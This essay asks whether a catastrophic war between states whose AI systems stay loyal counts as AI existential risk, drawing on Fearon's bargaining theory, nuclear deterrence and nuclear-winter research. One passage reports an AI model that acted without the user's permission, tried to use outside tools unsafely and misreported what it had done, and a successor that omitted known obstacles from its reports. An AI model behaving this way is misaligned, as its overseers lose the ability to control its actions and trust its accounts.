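# Whether a catastrophic war between states with aligned AI counts as AI existential risk

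## The case in question and the terms needed to classify it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Accounts of it usually start from one of two dangers, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) takes from the UK's AI Safety Summit of that year. One is that bad actors use AI to attack others, for instance with biological weapons or through computer networks. The other is that advanced systems escape human control. A war between states fits neither description well if the AI on each side does what its own government wants. No system has escaped control, and the governments giving the orders may sincerely believe that they are defending themselves. Hadshar mentions in a footnote that some scholars describe a third pathway,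 through interactions among several agents, and the war is probably closer to that one. Whether it would count as an AI existential catastrophe depends a good deal on how that term is defined.

### The two-state case

The case involves two rival states, A and B. Each government runs AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power: scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. Carlsmith (2021) uses roughly this list in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to describe the capabilities that worry him. Every system tries to do what its own government wants. None of them disobeys, deceives its operators, or follows a plan of its own. A and B go to war, and the war destroys humanity's future.

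This description leaves open what role the AI systems play in the war. They might pilot the weapons, design them, or only advise the people who fire them. They might do none of this and matter only because their existence made one government afraid of the other. The description does specify that each side's AI stays loyal to its government throughout, and that humanity loses its future anyway.

The motives for the war can differ, and two variants are worth keeping apart.

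In the conquest variant, A's government wants to dominate B. A's AI systems give it what looks like a winning plan, and it attacks. B's systems defend B as well as they can, the fighting escalates past anything A planned for, and nobody recovers.

In the fear variant, neither government wants anything the other has. Each thinks the other's AI may soon be able to disarm it, and each would rather move first than wait. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how AI might put states in this position. A nuclear power deters attack as long as it can retaliate after a first strike. AI that collects and processes data well enough might find the missiles, submarines and command systems that retaliation depends on. A government that doubts its arsenal would survive then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe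 add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

One historical comparison is with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilization quickly and all at once. According to one prominent interpretation, this contributed to a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but even if they mattered little, the comparison illustrates how a technology can work exactly as its builders intended and still make war more likely.

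The machines, their loyalties and the result are the same in both variants, so any difference in classification has to come from what the governments wanted. No government in either variant wants humanity's future destroyed. If one did, the case would be much easier to classify, since using obedient AI to cause extinction is misuse on almost any definition.

### What makes an outcome existential

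"Destroys humanity's future" is shorthand for an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. This is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord defines an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord alongside two older definitions by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in this context. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of an adverse outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2012 he changed the second half to refer to the loss of potential for *desirable* future development. The added word matters if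 one side wins the war. If A won and imposed a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, people and technology might carry on for a very long time, but the outcome could still meet the 2012 definition.

The definitions also differ in whose future counts. Bostrom's covers Earth-originating intelligent life, so if the war killed every human but some of the AI systems kept running, it is at least arguable whether that life would have ended. Ord's refers to humanity, which appears to settle the question, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his explanation that he did not mean to exclude animals, the environment or successors to our species. For the two-state case, the simplest assumption is that nothing of value carries on in humanity's place.

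The number of deaths alone does not determine whether a war is an existential catastrophe. A war that killed half of all people would fall short of the definition if the survivors could rebuild and achieve what humanity could have achieved before. Conversely, the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Existential catastrophe* says that humanity can lose its potential even if the species survives indefinitely. The entry also distinguishes existential catastrophe from the collapse of civilization, which qualifies only if it is global and meets other conditions.

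Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions because she thinks it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One choice she discusses is between *ex post* definitions, which look at what happens, and *ex ante* ones, which look at prospects. Suppose a war left a few million survivors with a one in ten chance of ever recovering. An *ex ante* definition could count the war as an existential catastrophe on the day the fighting stopped, because most of the expected value of the future had been lost. Under an *ex post* definition, one would have to wait to see whether the survivors recovered, and if they did, there would have been no existential catastrophe. The two-state case avoids this problem by stipulating that the loss is total and permanent, but a forecast about an actual war would still face it.

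### Aligned with whom

An AI is intent-aligned with an operator if it tries to do what that operator wants it to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, introduced this definition in 2018 in nearly these words. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes apples is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Likewise, a war-planning system that badly underestimates B's power to retaliate can be fully aligned with A's government, because it made that mistake, perhaps a fatal one, while trying to do what the government wants.

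Intent alignment also requires more than carrying out orders. Suppose A's president orders a strike, and A's AI can predict that B's reply will end civilization. The president does not want civilization to end, so a system that is trying to do what he wants would warn him before acting. In the two-state case, then, obedient AI and a reckless order are not quite enough to produce the catastrophe. Either the systems fail to foresee it, or the government hears the warning and takes the risk, or (as in the fear variant) the government thinks that holding back is more dangerous.

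The case also simplifies by treating a government as one operator with one set of wants, when real governments contain presidents, generals and ministries that disagree. This has some precedent in Carlsmith, who counts nations and corporations as "human" agents because humans make up their central part. He adds that this doesn't necessarily make them harmless.

A larger difficulty is that people use "alignment" for two relations, one between an AI and its operator and the other between an AI and humanity. In the war, an AI can have the first without the second. Christiano moved from the first to the second within a few sentences in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He first described an aligned AI as one that tries to do "what you want it to do", then as one that tries to do what "we" want. His stereotypical bad case was a system at cross purposes to humanity, one that wants paperclips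 while humanity wants to flourish. This shift causes no problem when there is a single AI and a single "we", because an AI that wants paperclips has failed both its operator and everyone else.

Hadshar's review has a similar ambiguity. She defines misalignment as AI systems developing goals that are "misaligned with human goals". But in both of the routes to misalignment she examines, the AI's goals differ from what its designers intended. In specification gaming, the system learns the goal its designers wrote down, which differs from the one they meant. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. Neither happens in the two-state case, because A's systems have exactly the goals A's government intends. Whether those count as "human goals" depends on which humans the definition refers to, since the people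 of B may not share them.

The AI in the two-state case is aligned with its operators by stipulation, but it is probably not aligned with humanity if that requires weighing the interests of people on the other side. Christiano's definition was never meant to cover everything that matters. In a talk on the state of the field, he presented alignment research as related to a "broader project of making AI go well". People still disagree about whether the gap between serving a government and serving humanity counts as misalignment.

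### A hypothetical that holds alignment fixed

The two-state case is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It assumes that AI does what its operator wants, in order to see what danger remains. Existing systems don't meet that assumption.

One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose planned release OpenAI scrapped in September 2026. The model had fallen short in internal alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. These are failures of alignment with the operator, which the two-state case assumes is in place.

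There is also evidence of progress. OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But this was only one test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself, and the next version still missed the company's bar on the same general trait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which the newsletter writer Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A government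 relying on such a system for war plans would not have the aligned AI that the two-state case assumes.

### Three questions inside one

AI risks are usually sorted into three categories. Misuse is harm that comes from what people choose to do with an AI that works as they intend, though some writers, including Whittlestone in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, limit the term to malicious purposes. Accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, including misalignment. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes the incentives among many actors, so that changing any one actor's behavior would not remove the risk.

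Someone who asks whether the two-state war "counts" as an AI existential catastrophe could be asking which of these categories it falls into, whether its outcome is bad and permanent enough to be existential, or whether AI caused it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

State A could use obedient AI to conquer state B in a short war that kills a million people. AI may well have caused that war, and it looks like misuse, but it isn't existential. Or A and B could destroy humanity's future in a nuclear war over a border, with weapons they have had for decades, in a crisis that would have run the same course if neither had owned any AI. That outcome is existential, but AI doesn't seem to be to blame, at least if a cause has to be something without which the result would not have happened. Whether AI was used in the fighting is a poor guide to whether it contributed to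 the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that even if no AI systems were used in the fighting, it would be correct to say AI had raised the risk of a nuclear war if it had made the arsenals look vulnerable.

Even if everyone agrees that the war was existential and that AI brought it about, the type of failure can still be in doubt. The conquest variant looks like misuse, because a government chose to attack and its AI helped. The fear variant looks more like structural risk, because replacing either government with a more peaceful one would not have removed the other's reason to strike.

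Carlsmith's report deals with one kind of AI existential catastrophe. His six-premise argument runs from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to an existential catastrophe, and its middle premises concern systems that seek power in *unintended* ways because of problems with their objectives. A's and B's systems have no such problems, so the two-state war falls outside the argument however terrible it is. But Carlsmith says that his is a specific worry and that there are other ways to be concerned about existential catastrophes resulting from AI, so his argument doesn't settle whether the war counts as one.

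## How states with obedient AI could go to war

War is destructive, and both sides usually know this before it starts. Whatever settlement A and B reach by fighting, both would have been better off agreeing to it without a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. He argues that, beyond showing that a government had something to gain from fighting, a good explanation has to show what kept two rational governments from finding a bargain they both preferred.

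In Fearon's example, two players can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides a and b, both prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

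As war gets more destructive, there is a wider range of bargains that both governments would prefer to fighting. This makes a war that destroys humanity's future harder to explain than an ordinary one, because almost any bargain would have been better for both sides. Obedient AI doesn't remove these bargains, but rational governments might still fail to reach one because they hide information from each other, can't rely on each other's promises, or can't divide what they are fighting over. Powerful AI could plausibly make all three problems worse.

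### Strength that is hard to count

Suppose each player in the $100 example is certain of winning. Each then values a fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Rational governments should realize that they can't both be right, and in principle they could share what they know. But each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says.

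Sometimes a government could prove its military strength only by revealing information that would help its enemy. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's intelligence service gave it a much more accurate picture of how the war would go than Russia had. Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise. According to Fearon, most historians of the case think Japan would have settled. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan might have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

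AI could put governments in a similar position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that current assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection published by RAND, that outsiders can roughly estimate a country's computing power because large data centers are easy to observe and few companies make the best chips. It is much harder to verify how the country uses that computing power. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so two governments with similar data centers could have AI of very different strength.

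Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies each of Fearon's mechanisms to an "AI takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research and greatly speeds up progress. He expects governments to have more secrets, and more valuable ones, during a takeoff. A government might believe it has a decisive technology but be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale, because its rival would learn from the demonstration and respond, which is roughly the problem Japan had in 1904.

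Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems through cyberattacks. Fearon, in his chapter of the 2025 collection, thinks this uncertainty might sometimes discourage war. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, both should be less confident about any complicated operation, which makes starting a war riskier. This only works if the two sides are roughly equal, because a side that could find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its rival's would have more reason for confidence.

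It is also unclear how often secrets about military strength have caused wars. If they were a major cause, leaders should sometimes see a rival stand firm in a crisis and conclude that it is stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of this. He suspected that the ordinary limits of human reasoning might explain more disagreements about military strength than secrecy does.

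### A promise that B would break

Even if two states know everything about each other, they may fail to make peace because one of them would later have no reason to keep its word. Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain preventive war, which a state starts to keep a rival from growing stronger.

His model has infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show how it works. In each period, A and B divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over a region. A war in the first period decides who holds the prize in both periods, and each side loses c by fighting. A wins with probability p if it fights in the first period and p′ if it fights in the second. B's AI is about to overtake A's, so p′ is lower than p.

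If A fights now, it expects 2p − c. If it waits, the most that B can concede in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period B is stronger and only has to offer A what A could get by fighting at that point. This is p′ − c, or nothing if that number is negative. So A fights now if

2p − c > 1 + max(0, p′ − c).

With p = 0.7, p′ = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the totals over both periods are:

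| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, with B conceding everything now and setting the terms later | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A binding deal that gives A 0.7 of the prize in each period | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides would prefer the binding deal to war. But A knows that in the second period B could demand 0.9 of the prize and A would have to accept. A therefore has little reason to trust B's promise to take only 0.3, so it attacks.

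Nobody in this example lies or miscalculates, and A doesn't need to expect an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise after its army had grown. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it alone produced the First World War, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

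AI could make the shift in power larger and faster. If A had expected its chance of winning to fall only from 0.7 to 0.6, peace would have been worth up to 1.5 to A, and it would not have attacked. An ordinary arms build-up is unlikely to cause a fall from 0.7 to 0.2 in a few years. Rendall and colleagues think AI could cause one if each generation of systems helped to build the next, since one state might then gain a decisive advantage very quickly.

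Such an advantage would also weaken the usual reason for keeping promises. Cotton-Barratt points out that states mostly keep commitments because they will deal with each other again and can expect punishment if they cheat. A state that controlled the whole world wouldn't have to worry about punishment. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also identifies commitment problems as the more important source of danger.

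Fearon mentions a remedy in which a rising state hands over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating territorial gains. Cotton-Barratt suggests early agreements to share the power that comes from AI. He specifies power because he thinks many people and institutions wouldn't be satisfied with a share of the wealth. B could, for instance, give A a copy of its best system. This would be easier than ceding a province, but A would still have to trust that the copy was genuine and that B wasn't already training something better.

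### A prize that cannot be shared

Fearon is less convinced that states fight because some prizes are indivisible. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, but the claimants' backers can usually pay each other off, trade concessions elsewhere, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation.

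AI might look like an exception if the first state to build the most advanced systems will dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of this belief, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" World domination is hard to divide, but A and B could still flip a coin for the lead, with the winner promising to share the benefits and leave the loser alone. The loser, however, would have to stop its own program and then trust a rival with overwhelming power. The coin flip fails because no one could enforce it, which seems to support Powell.

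Some disputes over AI might be harder to settle by dividing what is at stake. Cotton-Barratt imagines one government that opposes anyone having powerful AI while another is determined to build it, or a government that refuses to tolerate the creation of systems that could suffer. He still expects such disputes to be a minor cause of war.

### Why a ruinous war needs something more

None of this is enough to explain why A would start a war that destroys humanity's future. In the two-period example, A prefers even the worst peace once c rises above 0.4, because 1.4 − c is then less than 1. This limit rises when more periods are at stake. With ten periods and a total prize of 10, A would be willing to fight with c as high as 6. But A can never expect to win more than 70 percent of the total, so it would never knowingly fight if c equaled the full value of the prize.

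A might misjudge the losses it would suffer in a war, for instance because its loyal war-planning AI underestimates B's ability to retaliate. A might also hope to disarm B with a surprise attack. It would then expect light losses, but the weapons it failed to destroy would determine its actual losses.

A might also understand the danger and attack anyway. Suppose its losses would be 0.1 in a limited war and 5 in a ruinous one, counting the loss of the prize. A would still attack if it put the chance of ruin below about 6 percent. It would then be choosing a limited war that might become ruinous, as in the conquest variant.

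Finally, A's leaders might think peace would be nearly as bad as ruin. The example assumes that the worst peace leaves A with nothing in the second period, but governments can fear worse things than losing influence over a region. If A counts subjugation as a loss of 2, whether it comes through defeat or through a peace that B dictates, the highest cost A would accept rises from 0.4 to 1.8. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument that a race to build superintelligence makes war between great powers more likely if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival.

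### Attacking a rival's AI program

The most direct route to an AI-related war is probably an attack on a rival's AI program. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than humans and can improve itself. The attacker could be a state that fears being left behind or one that already has AGI and wants to keep its lead. In either case, leaders have to want to use force, and deterrence has to fail. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is.

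*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables that shape the risk of such a war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses RAND's research on the subject in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) and concludes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since teaching leaders how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason to attack.

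There is reason to doubt that leaders would act on such a belief. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing data centers in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

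China's leaders may not share the fear. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the view that China will watch American progress closely and that American security probably won't prevent this. It also offers the counterpoint that influential people in China appear more skeptical than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

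Rendall and colleagues don't think these reasons rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

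According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Nobody has observed a government making this choice, and there are no close precedents, so these are all judgments about how leaders would behave. Doubts about the danger seem stronger while superintelligence remains hypothetical, and weaker if a rival were clearly about to build it.

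### Threats to nuclear retaliation

Even a government that doesn't care about AI programs might fear losing the weapons it needs to retaliate, because a rival could use AI to find and destroy them. RAND (2018) held workshops on this subject and warned that AI could make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, deliberately or by accident.

Fearon's model shows why a first-strike advantage is dangerous. He compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.3 if it strikes second, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A will attack unless it gets more than 0.7 of the prize, and B will attack unless A gets less than 0.4, so no division satisfies both. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting instead, any share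 for A between 0.5 and 0.6 would keep the peace. A technology that makes a disarming strike look feasible makes peace harder to keep in two ways, because it increases the advantage of striking first and reduces the losses the attacker expects. Fearon doubts, however, that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. Even in July 1914, leaders didn't reason that one side would always want to attack.

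In his 2025 chapter, he argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike feasible against a state that has prepared for one. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys and isolate its command systems from outside networks. It could also hide weapons in the sea or smuggle them into the attacker's country, which would defeat even a perfect missile shield. A cyberattack would probably disable command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

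Fearon concludes that superior AI would give a state little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer weapons than the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, A has less to fear from falling behind than the two-period example suggests, because A can still threaten B's cities in the second period.

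This is a good argument against expecting a disarming strike to succeed, but a government might still fear one. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against existing forces, and that the response could bring a dangerous arms race. He thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about each side fearing the other in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears could make states quick to strike. Countermeasures also take time, and a sudden advance in AI might not leave enough.

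The argument also depends on what AI can do. Fearon says he isn't sure what could be done against AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes an extreme scenario in which a "wonder weapon" overrides a rival's cyber defenses and disables its command systems. In a commentary on the race between the United States and China, LawAI argues that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who gets AGI first. If deterrence survives, the winner won't rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins.

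### Less time and less human command

AI could also change how governments make decisions during a crisis. Rendall and colleagues expect states to race to automate warfare, which would leave leaders less time to think. The race might also tempt some leaders to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear arms, but it isn't clear that every nuclear power would respect this limit. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues think the idea might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

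Fear of a disarming strike and delegation to AI can reinforce each other. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, countries confident that they can retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A country that loses this confidence has more reason to automate, so that it can still respond if an attack kills its leaders.

Even an obedient system could launch by mistake in this role if a sensor failed or an adversary fed it false data. Rendall and colleagues note extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems.

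Governments might also hand decisions to AI without meaning to. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* recounts a press report that operators in Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to identify targets, approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession. The essay leaves open whether the system is just better than people at identifying targets. But if the same thing happened in a nuclear crisis, leaders might have less control over escalation than they thought.

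Mueller sets aside wars that start by accident, because he thinks there is strong historical evidence against them. If he is right, faster decisions and delegated command are more likely to escalate an existing crisis or small war than to start a war where there was no crisis. Escalation still matters in the two-state case, because the government that starts the war may expect it to stay limited.

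### Missing a peace that was available

So far, this section has mostly treated governments as rational and as single agents. Fearon made these assumptions to work out how war could happen even when they hold, and he didn't deny that irrational leaders and domestic politics also cause wars. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two dangers: "fundamental instability", where no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping, and "failure to navigate", where such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it.

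He sees several ways an AI takeoff could lead to the second danger. Technology might change so quickly that leaders misjudge their position and hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. A dictator who expects AI to keep him in power without much human support has less reason to care how unpopular a nuclear war would be. National pride could also lead governments to reject agreements that require them to give up some sovereignty. All of this could happen even if a government's AI served it loyally, although better advice might prevent some of the mistakes.

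After going through the mechanisms, Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of nuclear war to rise during an AI takeoff, though he doesn't give a firm probability. He starts from the thought that AI might be as likely to divide that risk by ten as to multiply it by ten. Even that would be alarming, because the yearly risk seems fairly low now, so a reduction would help only a little, but an increase could be catastrophic.

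His analysis excludes wars that misaligned AI starts deliberately, so the danger he describes resembles the one in the two-state case. He says he is unsure whether misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the biggest risk from AI. He still thinks the world should pay more attention to misaligned AI than it does now, and much more to the other ways a takeoff could end in catastrophe.

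## Whether such a war would be existential

To be existential, a war between A and B would have to kill everyone, leave survivors who never rebuild, or put the winner in permanent control of a world that had lost most of its potential. The two-state case assumes that one of these things happens, so it doesn't show how likely a real war is to go that far. Scientists have studied one part of that question, nuclear winter, for four decades.

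### Nuclear winter

After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields could rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain would not wash it out. It could block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that stayed out of the war. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The larger war might leave around 3 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people alive. The review considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

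These estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional exchange and found that much less soot would get there, which implies milder cooling and fewer deaths. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the simulation had too little fuel to burn, used winds that were too strong and stopped too early. It also left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into clouds, which helps to carry smoke upward. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team tried a range of fuel loads and said that its winds, at 2.4 meters per second, were weak enough for a firestorm. It accepted that dealing with the missing heat would take more work, which leaves an important part of the dispute unresolved.

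The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, doesn't settle whether a nuclear war would be existential. The committee did no modeling of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, ranging from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. It noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. The committee found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty also accumulates at each step from the detonations to their effects on society.

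Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect severe cooling, while critics of that view mostly work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. He thinks the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in playing down the danger, because a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would starve the attacker too. He may be right, and that is a reason to check their simulations carefully, but their motive can't be used to estimate how much soot a war would produce. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

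Even if the cooling were severe, the number of deaths would depend on how people responded to the loss of food. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* uses results from Xia and colleagues to estimate that cooling of 1.5°C would cut available calories by almost 10 percent. People waste much of what they grow or feed it to livestock, so an effective response could, on this view, avert famine in all but the most severe catastrophes. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets that people could still produce in one of the severe cases, with 150 million tonnes of soot. This work relies on climate models because nobody has observed a nuclear winter. It is also unclear how well industry and trade would keep functioning, though a world war would presumably damage both.

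The dispute over soot matters less for extinction than it first appears, because billions of people would survive even if the more pessimistic scientists were right about everything.

### Killing everyone

In 2025 a RAND team published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside the question of whether AI would try to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

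RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concludes that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to kill everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

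Pathogens looked more dangerous. One that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

The team also considered deliberate warming of the planet. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make Earth uninhabitable.

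According to Vermeer, none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. In a war between A and B, the governments already control the weapons and factories, and plenty of people would help in secret as part of their jobs. But neither government wants everyone dead, so neither has a reason to send loyal AI systems after isolated islanders once the main fighting is over.

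The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on public awareness of such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, and it would have billions of years to finish. This seems a fair criticism of the RAND study as an account of AI takeover. It is less relevant to a war between two states, unless someone wins that much control and then decides to use it to kill everyone.

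A bigger limitation is that the war might involve weapons nobody has built yet. Samuel Martin imagines a "60 Second War" in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk that uses "misuse" for catastrophes resulting mainly from human decisions. China invades Taiwan, perhaps to get ahead in AI, and the United States defends Taiwan. By then both countries have automated much of their weapons research and production. They have drone swarms and targeted bioweapons, and possibly self-replicating nanotechnology. Each fears that a first strike by the other would leave it unable to retaliate, and both have delegated so many decisions to AI that nobody can recall the forces. The war destabilizes the biosphere and leaves a human population too small to replace itself.

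Martin raises a serious objection to his own scenario. A bioweapon that spreads to everyone has little military use, and both countries have strong reasons to avoid weapons that the rest of the world condemns. He answers that the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program for a long time despite its doubtful military value, and that leaders might convince themselves that ordinary nuclear deterrence was no longer enough. He still thinks the most contentious part of the scenario is the assumption that both sides would build such weapons and use them as a last resort. That seems right, since the Soviet example is evidence that states will build these weapons but not that they will use them.

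A new weapon could increase existential risk even if it didn't make war more likely. In Martin's example, raising the yield of nuclear weapons from megatons to gigatons probably wouldn't add much tension between states, but a war that started for some other reason would pose a greater existential risk.

### Collapse without recovery

Collapse is easier to bring about than extinction, but it only counts as existential if it is permanent. There is little direct evidence about whether it would be, because no worldwide industrial civilization has ever collapsed. Vermeer's figure of a few thousand people concerns the survival of the species, but the descendants of those survivors might live as farmers for a very long time without rebuilding an industrial civilization.

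Martin is cautiously optimistic that civilization would recover from a nuclear war. He thinks the damage might be permanent, but points out that humans and nature have proven resilient, and that people in shelters could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild. Rebuilding would be much easier with three billion survivors than with a few thousand.

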